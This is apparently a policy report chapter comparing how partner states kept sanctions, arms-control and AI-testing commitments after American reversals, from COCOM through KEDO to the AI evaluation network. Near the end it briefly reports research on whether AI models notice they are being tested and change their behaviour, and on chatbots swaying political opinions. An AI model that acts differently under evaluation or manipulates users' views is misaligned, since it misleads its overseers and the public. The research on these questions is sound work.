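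The case counts against Martin less than it first seems to, even though the United States had banned all its own trade with China and an institution was in place. The ban cost the United States relatively little. Foreign trade was worth about 4 per cent of national income there, compared with about 10 per cent in Western Europe. The partners also kept most of what they had promised. They dropped the extra restrictions, which traders could evade by sending goods through Russia, but kept the common list. COCOM merged the two lists in 1958 and lasted until 1994.

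### Grain and the Siberian pipeline, 1980 to 1982

President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later the other main exporters, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, promised not to take advantage of the restrictions. Soviet buyers then offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Within days Argentina's agriculture minister announced that the country would not take part in the embargo, and in April it signed a five-year deal. According to Drezner, Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported 31 million tonnes that year, a record.

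President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, as he had promised American farmers. The partners had broken their word a year earlier, so his reversal can't have been the cause. The episode is better evidence for Drezner's account of loose coalitions, because no organisation monitored the promise and a single exporter could undo much of the others' sacrifice.

The reversal did affect the next sanctions dispute. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American licences. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Companies in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy had already signed contracts to supply equipment for it. Six weeks after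 extending the ban, Reagan renewed the existing grain agreement with Moscow for another year. He was therefore asking the Europeans to give up a large industrial order during a recession while American farmers sold wheat to the Soviet Union.

They refused. Britain ordered its companies to honour their contracts, using a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade. France gave a similar order to Dresser France, a Texan company's subsidiary, which then shipped its compressors. Washington denied American oil and gas technology to the companies that delivered. American firms were losing business too, and they lobbied against the sanctions. Members of Congress introduced bills to end them, which Martin takes as a sign that Congress would not have backed a trade war. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November in return for allied promises to study East–West trade, though France denied having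 agreed to anything. The gas began to flow in 1984.

As Martin's theory predicts, the Europeans did not follow a leader that had just spared its own farmers. But they might have refused anyway, because they wanted the gas and the jobs, and many of them thought trade with Moscow made Europe safer. There is no way to know whether they would have joined if the grain embargo had still been in force in 1982.

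### Iran: governments stayed, firms left

Secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign firms for dealing with the target, allow a leading state to change what happens in a partner country without persuading its government. Washington had used them against Iran before, in a 1996 act that threatened foreign firms investing in Iranian energy. The EU responded with a blocking statute, a law forbidding European firms to comply. In 1998 Washington waived the penalties for Total, a French oil company with a large Iranian gas contract. Despite this apparent victory for the European governments, Drezner judges that the act helped keep any appreciable amount of foreign capital out of Iran.

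Europe later joined in sanctioning Iran. In 2012 the EU banned imports of Iranian oil, and its trade in goods with Iran fell from almost €28 billion in 2011 to about €6 billion in 2013. In return for this lost trade, Europe got the nuclear deal of 2015. Iran accepted close inspections and limits on enriching uranium, and the United States, the EU, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift sanctions. By 2017 the EU's trade with Iran had recovered to about €21 billion.

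President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored all the American sanctions, including the secondary ones, by November. The partners' commitment was now to keep trading with Iran. That trade would normally have been profitable, but American penalties made it costly.

Britain, France, Germany and the EU stayed in the deal. In August 2018 the EU extended the old blocking statute to the restored sanctions. A European firm that obeyed the sanctions without permission would break EU law, and a firm that lost money because of them could sue for damages. But a firm could escape the statute by saying it had left Iran for ordinary business reasons, and national authorities rarely punished anyone.

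Total had returned to Iran in 2017 to develop another part of the same gas field. It had spent less than €40 million on the project by the time Trump left the deal. It had more than $10 billion invested in the United States, and American banks took part in over 90 per cent of its financing. Total asked for a waiver, did not get one this time, and left. The carmakers Peugeot and Daimler, the engineering company Siemens and the shipping line Maersk also withdrew or cut back. The EU cleared its public lender, the European Investment Bank, to lend in Iran, but the bank raises much of its money on international markets and its president said it could not play an active part.

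In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany founded INSTEX, a company meant to allow trade with Iran without the American financial system. It would match payments so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. Suppose a French shop owes an Iranian farmer €100 for pistachios, and an Iranian hospital owes a German manufacturer €100 for medicine. The shop pays the manufacturer and the hospital pays the farmer, which settles both debts without a bank transfer between Europe and Iran.

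This works only when trade is fairly balanced, but EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to €0.7 billion in 2019, mostly because refiners stopped buying Iranian oil. Total trade fell to about €5 billion, less than in 2013, when the EU had its own sanctions on Iran. INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in March 2020. Its ten shareholder states closed it in 2023 and blamed Iranian obstruction.

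The governments kept the diplomatic part of their promise for several years. When the United States tried to restore UN sanctions in 2020, they and most other members of the Security Council rejected the attempt. But Iran had begun to exceed the limits on its nuclear programme in 2019, citing the American exit and Europe's failure to deliver the trade it had promised. It later enriched uranium close to weapons grade and supplied drones to Russia. In October 2023 the Europeans kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. In August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany themselves started the procedure to restore UN sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and the EU restored its own the next day.

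The Europeans formally kept to the deal for seven years, but by 2019 Iran had lost most of the trade it had signed the deal to get.

### Russia: a lower price cap without Washington

The EU's trade in goods with Russia fell from about €258 billion in 2021 to €68 billion in 2024. American trade with Russia fell by a larger proportion, but from only about $36 billion. Sanctions have therefore burdened the partners much more than the leader, the opposite of what Martin would recommend to a state recruiting followers.

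One of the joint measures was a price cap of $60 a barrel on Russian oil, which the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada introduced in 2022. It applies to oil sold to countries such as India, China and Turkey. Firms that ship, insure or finance the oil face penalties if it sells for more, as tu.no's *EU låser oljepristaket i ny sanksjonspakke mot Russland* explains. By 2025 Russian oil was often selling for less than $60, so the cap no longer had much effect.

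The Trump administration that took office in January 2025 wanted a peace deal and did not agree to lower the oil price cap. In July the EU and Britain decided to lower it anyway, to $47.60 from September. Japan, Canada and Australia followed. The EU also adopted a formula that sets the cap 15 per cent below the recent average price. As prices fell, this brought the cap to about $44 in February 2026.

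The partners could lower the cap without Washington because it depends mainly on shipping and insurance firms in their own jurisdictions. Greek companies run one of the world's largest tanker fleets, and insurers in London and elsewhere in Europe cover most ocean shipping. Washington could have made the lower cap more effective, and Russia avoids much of it by using a shadow fleet of old tankers with obscure owners and insurers. But the Europeans did not need American permission to restrict their own firms, whereas with Iran they had needed firms to risk American sanctions by continuing to trade.

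American policy has since moved both away from its partners' position and towards it. In February 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution condemning the invasion, and for most of that year it added no major sanctions. On 22 October it imposed blocking sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, a week after Britain had sanctioned both. This brought American policy closer to that of its partners, but it also caused trouble for Germany, which had to ask the United States to exempt Rosneft's German refineries, under German government control since 2022. In November an American draft peace plan proposed lifting sanctions on Russia in stages.

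The partners also changed their rules. EU sanctions normally lapse unless all the members renew them every six months, so one government can threaten to end them. In December 2025 the EU used emergency powers to freeze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money indefinitely. This removed each member's veto over the freeze and made it harder for others to bargain the money away. The case fits Early and Spice's theory, because a fairly small organisation with many other benefits to offer kept its members together. But the EU's unanimity rule was one of the main dangers to the sanctions.

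By mid-2026 EU members were finding it harder to agree. In July they spent weeks arguing over their 21st package of sanctions since the invasion, which Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* calls "watered-down". The oil price cap was about to jump under the existing formula. Members froze it at $44, but only after Greece won an exemption that lets its shipping industry keep carrying Russian liquefied gas from the Arctic. Tu.no reports that Portugal and France objected to a ban on Russian cod and pollock, which was dropped, and that Bulgaria kept the head of the Russian Orthodox Church off the list. Members also put off a visa ban on Russians who had fought in Ukraine, though they did add 32 banks to the sanctions.

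This shows some weakening of the sanctions at the margins, with each government protecting an industry or a relationship of its own. But almost two years after the change of administration in Washington, the partners were still adding to the main restrictions. On 16 November 2026 the EU added another 12 people and 101 organisations to its sanctions list (Council of the EU, *Ukraine*, 2026). Nearly 50 of the organisations were banks or other financial institutions, and the list also included the owners of large online retailers (The Brussels Times, *EU targets Russian banks, energy firms, offshore traders in new sanctions*, 2026). A week later the EU was pursuing a further package aimed at banks, athletes and, this time, soldiers (Euronews, *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package*, 2026).

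### Which commitments held

| Partners' commitment | What they did | Did Washington punish them for keeping it? | Could they keep it without American help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra limits on trade with China | Dropped them in 1957, kept the common list | No | Yes, but goods could go through Russia |
| Restraint on grain sales, 1980 | Abandoned it within months | No | Only if every large exporter took part |
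| Pipeline contracts, 1982 | Kept them | Yes, for a few months | Mostly |
| Trade under the Iran deal | Firms stopped within about a year | Yes | No, because firms needed American banks and customers |
| Cap on the price of Russian oil | Lowered it, with exemptions elsewhere in the sanctions | No | Largely |

The pipeline contracts differ from the other commitments in this list because the Europeans had made them with Moscow and their own companies, and Washington wanted them broken. They are useful mainly for comparison with Iran. European governments used similar laws to defy American penalties both times, but succeeded only in 1982. That year they had to protect a handful of companies that had already signed contracts and built much of the equipment. A government can order a company to deliver a compressor, but it can't realistically order thousands of firms to look for new business in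 Iran. Banks had also become far more exposed to American penalties by 2018. A partner government's promise had little effect where it depended on private firms that had more to lose in the United States.

Washington wanted its partners to keep their promises in 1957 and 1980, so American punishment does not explain those failures. The partners had stopped believing that their sacrifice achieved anything. China could get the embargoed goods through the Soviet Union in 1957, and the Soviet Union could get grain from Argentina in 1980. Russia also evades the oil price cap, but it earns less when it has to use the shadow fleet, so one partner's effort still has some effect when other traders cheat.

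Institutions have a mixed record in these cases. COCOM did not prevent the break of 1957, though it probably limited it to the extra items, and the EU has kept its members united on sanctions against Russia. The grain exporters had no institution and stopped cooperating fastest. Drezner would expect this pattern, but the grain exporters also had the least at stake in Afghanistan.

Three other explanations fit the cases about as well. The simplest is that governments keep sanctions against states that frighten them. Russia invaded a country on the EU's border, whereas Britain in 1957 did not feel threatened by China, and Argentina in 1980 had no quarrel with the Soviet Union. On this view, European governments would have kept their Russia sanctions whatever institutions or means they had, and the American reversal made almost no difference.

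Closeness to a threat overlaps with fear of it, but geography can't fully explain partners' choices on sanctions. West Germany wanted the pipeline in 1982 even though it was as near to Soviet troops as anyone. Japan and Australia, both far from Ukraine, also lowered the oil cap, perhaps partly out of loyalty to Europe or concern about China.

Market exposure is the hardest explanation to rule out. Greece protected its shipping, Portugal and France protected their fish supplies, and Britain protected its exports in 1957. By 2025 Europe had already lost most of its Russian trade and found other suppliers, so another year of sanctions cost it much less than the first. Losses already taken would make partners look loyal even if their commitment had weakened. Fear, distance and trade changed together across the cases, and five commitments are too few to separate their effects.

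For AI, the Iran case is the most troubling, because testing, like trade with Iran, depends on private companies. After an American reversal, a government can keep funding its institute and attending meetings, as the Europeans kept attending meetings on Iran, but companies may decide that giving foreign testers access is not worth a dispute with Washington. The United States can also press firms in partner countries in other ways, including through its controls on AI chips. The Russian case is more encouraging for partners that own something the coalition needs. But most of their governments took the Russian threat seriously before they were asked to give anything up, and few governments have yet shown similar alarm about AI.

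## Arms-control cases: what outlived an American exit

Fear of Russia may be the main reason European governments have kept up their sanctions. South Korea had at least as much reason to fear North Korea in the 1990s, and it paid most of the cost of an agreement meant to stop the North from building nuclear weapons. After the United States turned against that agreement, South Korea continued the project for almost three years and then gave it up.

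### KEDO: South Korea paid, Washington decided

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze a reactor and other plants that could supply plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised to provide two light-water reactors, whose waste is harder to turn into weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was running.

The reactors would cost about $4.6 billion. American negotiators saw at once that their government would not pay that much, so they insisted on an international consortium (Aoki 2017, *KEDO*). The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995, and the EU joined its board in 1997. South Korea offered 70 per cent of the reactors' cost and Japan about $1 billion, while the United States paid for most of the oil. Domestic support for the project in each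 country depended partly on the other countries' payments. American officials told Congress that the allies were bearing most of the cost, and Japan's foreign ministry wanted more members so that it could defend its own share.

President George W. Bush was openly sceptical, telling South Korea's president in March 2001 that North Korea had to prove its nuclear intentions before any diplomacy, according to *The Unfinished Project* by Chang (2006), who was chairman of KEDO's board. American payments nevertheless kept rising, to a peak of $90.5 million in 2002, and KEDO poured the first concrete for the reactors that August. In October American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. A month later KEDO's board "suspended" the oil shipments instead of ending them, which the Los Angeles Times (2002) describes as a concession to South Korea.

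Nearly all the American money had paid for oil, so the funding then almost disappeared, as the figures in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin 2005) show.

| Member | Paid to KEDO, 1995–2004 | Paid in 2003 and 2004 | Last two years as a share of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $1,364 million | $470 million | 34% |
| Japan | $481 million | $148 million | 31% |
| United States | $405 million | $3.7 million | 1% |
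| EU | $121 million | $2.4 million | 2% |

South Korea and Japan supplied 99 per cent of the money the four members contributed in those two years. Judged by spending alone, they kept their commitment in full. But KEDO quietly slowed the work before suspending it from December 2003, so much of the money went on winding down contracts and looking after a half-built site. The workforce there fell from more than 1,400 at the end of 2001 to about a hundred caretakers by 2005.

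The EU was the first partner to stop paying. Within weeks of the uranium news, the European Parliament decided to withhold the 2003 contribution, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. But European diplomats kept defending the project. In March 2004, the EU's representative on the board proposed that KEDO finish the reactors and run them itself for 30 or 50 years under international inspection. A former KEDO insider, in 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), remembers the Europeans as the most sensible members to the end, by which time they had little money at stake.

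Japan paid for longer, but its public turned against North Korea over the kidnapping of Japanese citizens, and its government came to want the project closed. South Korea resisted closure in 2003 and 2004. In July 2005 it offered to send the North two million kilowatts of electricity if the North dismantled its nuclear programme. The offer meant abandoning the reactors. That September the American envoy, Christopher Hill, announced that Washington supported ending KEDO by the end of the year. Nobody had warned KEDO, which still had workers in North Korea. The board agreed in principle in November and formally ended the project on 31 May 2006, when the reactors were about a third built.

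South Korea also paid to close the project. It had contributed about $1.14 billion of the $1.56 billion that members spent on the reactors, while Japan contributed $407 million and the EU $18 million, according to Lee's *It's official, KEDO is finished* (2006). Seoul tried and failed to divide the closing costs, estimated at $200 million, among the members. Its state electricity company took them on in exchange for reactor parts that officials valued at about $800 million. The government had borrowed to finance the project and still services the debt. By late 2024 it had paid 1.88 trillion won in interest, more than the 1.37 trillion it originally lent for the project, according to Asia Economy's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*. KEDO still formally exists and sends North Korea a claim for damages every year.

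### Who ended KEDO?

KEDO's board blamed North Korea, which had expelled international inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in February 2005, announced that it had nuclear weapons. The insider in 38 North blames the Bush administration, which "pushed it off a cliff". Both explanations fit the dates. Even with full American support, a South Korean government would have struggled to defend the spending after North Korea restarted its plutonium reactor.

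But South Korea could not have finished the reactors alone, however much it spent and whatever the North did. Their main components used American technology, and as Aoki explains, nobody could deliver those without a nuclear cooperation agreement between Washington and Pyongyang, which the US Senate would have had to approve.

South Korea also had its own reason to continue the KEDO project. The project gave it daily contact with North Koreans when the two governments had few other channels, and a South Korean official at KEDO called this "a camouflaged inter-Korean dialogue". By 2005 Seoul was paying for an industrial park and rail links in the North separately from KEDO, so it could give up the reactors and still keep much of what it had valued in the project.

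### Two-party treaties: missile defence and START II

Russia is a rival of the United States with a nuclear arsenal of similar size, so its behaviour is poor evidence of loyalty among smaller partners. Also, when one party leaves a two-party treaty, the other has no treaty left to keep. Russia's responses do show what happens to mutual restraint after one side drops it, and a pause agreement between the United States and China would depend on such restraint.

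The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred both superpowers from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that a good defence on one side would push the other to build more missiles. President Bush gave six months' notice and took the United States out on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia cited the American exit as a reason in its statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002).

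Russia renounced START II after the American exit, a step that Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls more symbolic than substantive. START II had never taken effect. Russia had ratified it in 2000 on conditions that the United States never met, and in May 2002 the two presidents had signed a replacement with a limit of 2,200 warheads. Russia also disliked START II because it would have had to scrap its multi-warhead missiles and build many expensive single-warhead ones to keep level with the United States. The American exit gave Moscow an excuse to drop a commitment it had never wanted. The ban on multi-warhead missiles was a real loss, however, since the replacement did not include it.

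Before the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia had argued that the whole framework of offensive arms control depended on it, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002) records. The UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5 for preserving the treaty, with 62 abstentions. When the United States left, most governments said almost nothing. Russia's defence minister called the American defences "virtual" and saw no need to respond at once, according to Boese's *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (2002). An early review, the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*, found no country known to have started or expanded an arms build-up because of the exit, but warned that a reaction might take time.

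In March 2018, about 16 years after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President Vladimir Putin unveiled a set of new nuclear weapons, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He presented them as Russia's answer to the American exit, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

### Restraint without inspectors: the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. The United States began accusing Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 and left in August 2019.

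Russia then announced that it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did. TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment* reports that Russia dropped this promise on 4 August 2025, giving American plans to station missiles in Germany as one reason. By Moscow's account, its restraint outlasted the treaty by six years. NATO governments never believed this, because they thought Russia had already deployed the missile that caused the dispute. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could settle the matter by inspection, and the public record would look much the same whether Russia had kept its promise or not.

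The smaller states with the most at stake were not parties to the treaty, so they had no commitments of their own under it to keep when the United States left. European NATO members had lived within range of these missiles in the 1980s, and some had urged Washington to save the treaty. They depended on the United States for their defence, however, and endorsed its exit. In 2024 Germany agreed to host the new American missiles.

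### New START: ten months without limits

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia was the first to pull back, refusing in August 2022 to readmit American inspectors. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the whole treaty but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

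New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington did not take up the offer. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Six months later, there had been little or no dialogue. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the Americans wanted a better agreement that included China. At the end of September, Putin's spokesman was still complaining that talks were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

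There is no sign yet of a rush to build. Russia's envoy in Geneva conceded in July that the United States had not announced any increase in warheads, though he said it had confirmed that it was ready to load reserve warheads and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (*Гатилов*, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). Much of what is known about these months comes from Russian officials and state media, who have an interest in blaming Washington. Satellite images show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. If either side went above 1,550 warheads, its rival would probably suspect it before anyone could show it.

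Russia's allies had no part in the decision. In November 2026, the members of its military alliance of former Soviet states said they regretted that the limits had lapsed, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). A week later, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but they set no new limits.

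### Open Skies: 32 members and no Russia

A treaty with many members can continue after one of them leaves. The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice and photograph military sites. Small states without spy satellites gained most, since they could join an ally's flight or buy copies of the images, which are available to every member.

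The United States announced its exit from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left that November. It complained that Russia was restricting flights over its Baltic territory of Kaliningrad and along its border with Georgia. Many European members shared the complaint but thought the treaty was still worth having, and none followed the United States in leaving.

After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass images of Russian territory to Washington and would keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. They did not give the guarantees it wanted, and Russia left in December 2021. Its demand was partly a pretext, but it also reflected a real imbalance, because the United States could see Russia through its allies' photographs while Russia could no longer fly over the United States.

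The other 32 of the treaty's 34 members, including Belarus, are still in it. They meet in Vienna, maintain aircraft and sensors, and fly over one another. Germany bought and equipped an Airbus for these flights shortly before the American exit. But most of these states are NATO allies that joined mainly to watch Russia, so the treaty lost most of its use when Russia left. It is as clear a case of hollowing out as any in this report, although the remaining members are doing everything they promised.

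Staying in the Open Skies Treaty costs the remaining members little and keeps their crews and procedures ready in case Russia returns, as in the earlier example of a member that stays through bad years to avoid the cost of rejoining. President Biden had criticised the American exit as a candidate, but his administration told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not rejoin. The air force also retired its two Open Skies aircraft, which makes an American return harder.

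### The nuclear test ban: performance without ratification

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, but the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology, including the United States, have ratified it, so the Senate's vote kept it from binding anyone.

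The other signatories continued with the treaty. About 50 states had ratified it when the Senate refused to, and more than 120 have done so since, including Russia only months later, in 2000. The members also built most of the monitoring network after the vote, and more than 300 of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories are now working. The network monitors ground vibrations, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's tests, including a small one in 2006, when many stations were still missing.

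A permanent organisation in Vienna runs the network with a few hundred staff and a budget of roughly $130 million a year. Members pay according to their wealth and in return receive the data, which they also use for tsunami warnings and tracking radioactive leaks, so the network is partly a club good.

This is the best record in the section, but two things weaken it as evidence that partners can do without the leader. First, partners have never had to replace American money. The United States has kept paying a little over a fifth of the budget and hosting dozens of stations, although the Bush administration withheld the part of its contribution meant for on-site inspections. Second, the system still lacks its final step, on-site inspection of suspected test sites, because inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires American ratification.

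The ban on nuclear explosions has also required less sacrifice than it appears. Most members have no nuclear weapons and had already promised never to acquire any. Britain used to test in Nevada and could hardly have continued after the United States stopped in 1992. France gave up more because it dismantled its Pacific test site, which it cannot easily reverse. The United States, Russia and China had each stopped testing by 1996 and have kept to a moratorium partly for their own reasons. If one of them resumed, it would encourage the others to test and learn from the results too. As of October 2025, only North Korea had openly tested since India and Pakistan in 1998.

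That restraint has come under strain. In November 2023, 24 years after the Senate vote, Russia revoked its ratification, explicitly to match the American position. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary explained within days that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Meanwhile, the ambiguous announcement had led Putin to ask his officials for proposals on preparing Russia's own tests, although neither country had resumed explosive testing.

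In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The head of the test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. The network reliably detects only explosions above about 500 tonnes of TNT, so the reply did not disprove the accusation. But it gave smaller governments an assessment from a source other than Washington or Beijing, which their own dues had helped to fund.

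### Landmines: members leave without a leader's exit

The five countries that left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 are a useful contrast, because no leading state had abandoned it. The United States never joined the treaty, the 1997 Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines, but its own policy on mines has changed repeatedly. President Obama restricted their use in 2014, President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and President Biden restored most of them in 2022. No member left the treaty soon after any of these changes.

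The members that left the Mine Ban Treaty were those most exposed to Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each exit took effect six months after notice, the last in February 2026. All five governments said that Russia's war on Ukraine had changed their security and that they might need mines to slow an invasion. Finland left even though it had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012.

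The United States may still have had some influence. In March 2025, two weeks after Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the mine-ban treaty. A government that doubts its ally's protection has more reason to want mines. But the ministers did not give this as their reason, and Lithuania had already begun to leave a similar treaty on cluster bombs before the pause, so the threat from Russia is the simpler explanation. That threat does not explain every choice, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in.

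The landmine treaty lost only 3 per cent of its members. But a country with no hostile neighbour sacrifices almost nothing by giving up landmines, so we learn little from its decision to stay. Most members bordering Russia, for which the promise had become a real sacrifice, left within a year. If developers in a few member countries came close to the frontier, an AI coalition could follow the same pattern, keeping the members without developers while the few whose restraint mattered had the most reason to leave.

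### Do bodies with their own staff last longer?

People who design agreements often recommend a permanent body with its own inspectors and budget, arguing that it can keep working while governments quarrel. Heinkelmann-Wild's statistics on American exits support this advice, since institutions with large secretariats and monitoring powers held up better. The evidence from the arms-control cases is more mixed.

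| Arrangement | Staff and money | After the American reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban organisation | Permanent staff, yearly dues | Built most of its network |
| KEDO | Permanent staff, contributions from members | Stopped building within about a year, ended in under four |
| UN weapons inspectors in Iraq | UN staff, paid from Iraqi oil sales | Left before the invasion of March 2003 |
| Open Skies | No inspectorate of its own | Still flying, but not over Russia |
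| ABM, INF and New START | National inspectors or satellites | No treaty, some voluntary restraint |

The test-ban organisation is the strongest example of smaller partners keeping their commitments. Its monitoring stations send data every day without a new decision by ministers, and its engineers kept installing stations through four American presidencies that failed to secure ratification. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also kept working in Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal, until Iran restricted them.

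KEDO's New York offices, experienced staff and working relationship with the North Koreans did not protect it. Its headquarters staff fell from 50 at the end of 2001 to 38 in 2005, and to 26 in a later count by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The staff could not make the board keep the building site open. The UN inspectors in Iraq had a more independent income than any of the others, because a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for them. The United States voted for their return in November 2002, but four months later it prepared to invade, and they had to leave for their own safety.

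The comparison is also biased against treaties without staff. All three of the treaties that disappeared had only two parties, so they would have ended with or without a secretariat. Governments also tend to give permanent staff to the bodies they value most, and those bodies would last longer anyway. Open Skies is a partial test because it has many members but no inspectorate. It has survived in form, but one case is not enough to separate the effect of staff from the effect of having many members.

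These bodies differed more sharply in whether they could work without the leading state's permission. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and seismometers in Kazakhstan or Norway will record it even if the testing government objects. KEDO needed American reactor technology, and the inspectors in Iraq could work only as long as the United States did not invade. Money mattered less. The American share of the test-ban budget is about $30 million a year, which Europe and Japan could cover if they chose to, and South Korea and Japan were already paying for most of the reactors when American money for KEDO stopped. An international AI testing body with excellent staff and secure long-term funding could still depend on the leading state's permission, as KEDO did, because foreign testers cannot detect an unreleased model on a company's servers from outside.

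## AI coalitions for testing frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Like KEDO, the Network of government testing bodies began as an American project. In November 2024 the Biden administration invited technical experts from ten members to San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The US AI Safety Institute chaired the Network. Trump had won the election two weeks earlier, so the other nine members knew from the start that the chair's policy might soon change.

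*U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the institute, lists the members' commitments. They agreed to work together on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information with countries at every stage of development, and that assessments of an AI system's risks should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. Members could meet most of these commitments by sending staff to workshops.

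The money announced at the meeting was for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text. The United States pledged $3.8 million for the first year through USAID, which the next administration gutted within months. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, a total almost twice the US pledge. Australia pledged about $1.4 million a year, and foundations and a fund backed by AI developers supplied the rest. The announced total of more than $11 million includes only the first year of South Korea's pledge.

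### Three joint tests, two of them without the United States

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test shortly before the San Francisco meeting, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and how often it made things up when it should have relied on a text it was given. The most useful finding was that small differences in method, or in how a team had optimised the model to run, could change the results. A coalition has to solve this problem early, because otherwise two governments could test the same system, get different results and distrust each other's work.

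A second and third test followed in 2025. Singapore's institute led the second, which compared two downloadable models in ten languages using more than 6,000 prompts. The testers found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that AI graders did not always agree with human ones. The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and covered leaks of private information, fraud and cyberattacks. Its designers were again more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored.

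According to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the United States took part in neither. Britain helped to lead both. The partners therefore continued the joint work after the chair stopped contributing. But the work took only staff time, and at least the first two tests required little secrecy and no awkward negotiations with a company, because anyone could download the models. Their cooperation is weak evidence that the same governments would share findings about an unreleased model.

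### New names, and what the British institute stopped testing

In 2025 the United States and Britain proposed renaming the Network, and the other members refused. Rachovitsa quotes the director of South Korea's institute, who responded to the new American and British policies by saying, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

At a meeting in San Diego that December, the members accepted a new name that dropped the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announces that the group has become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The United States had given up the chair and missed two tests, but the British government still listed it as a member.

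Britain had already removed "safety" from its institute's name, and the institute also gave up some work. In 2023 the government had promised that the institute would study bias and misinformation. After the renaming, the institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Rachovitsa adds that references to "societal impacts" disappeared from the institute's public material, and concludes that it now works only on security.

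That conclusion goes too far, because the institute seems to have dropped one politically awkward subject and kept most of the others. In 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can sway people's political opinions. By May 2026 it was studying whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. Neither subject is security in the narrow sense of keeping attackers out.

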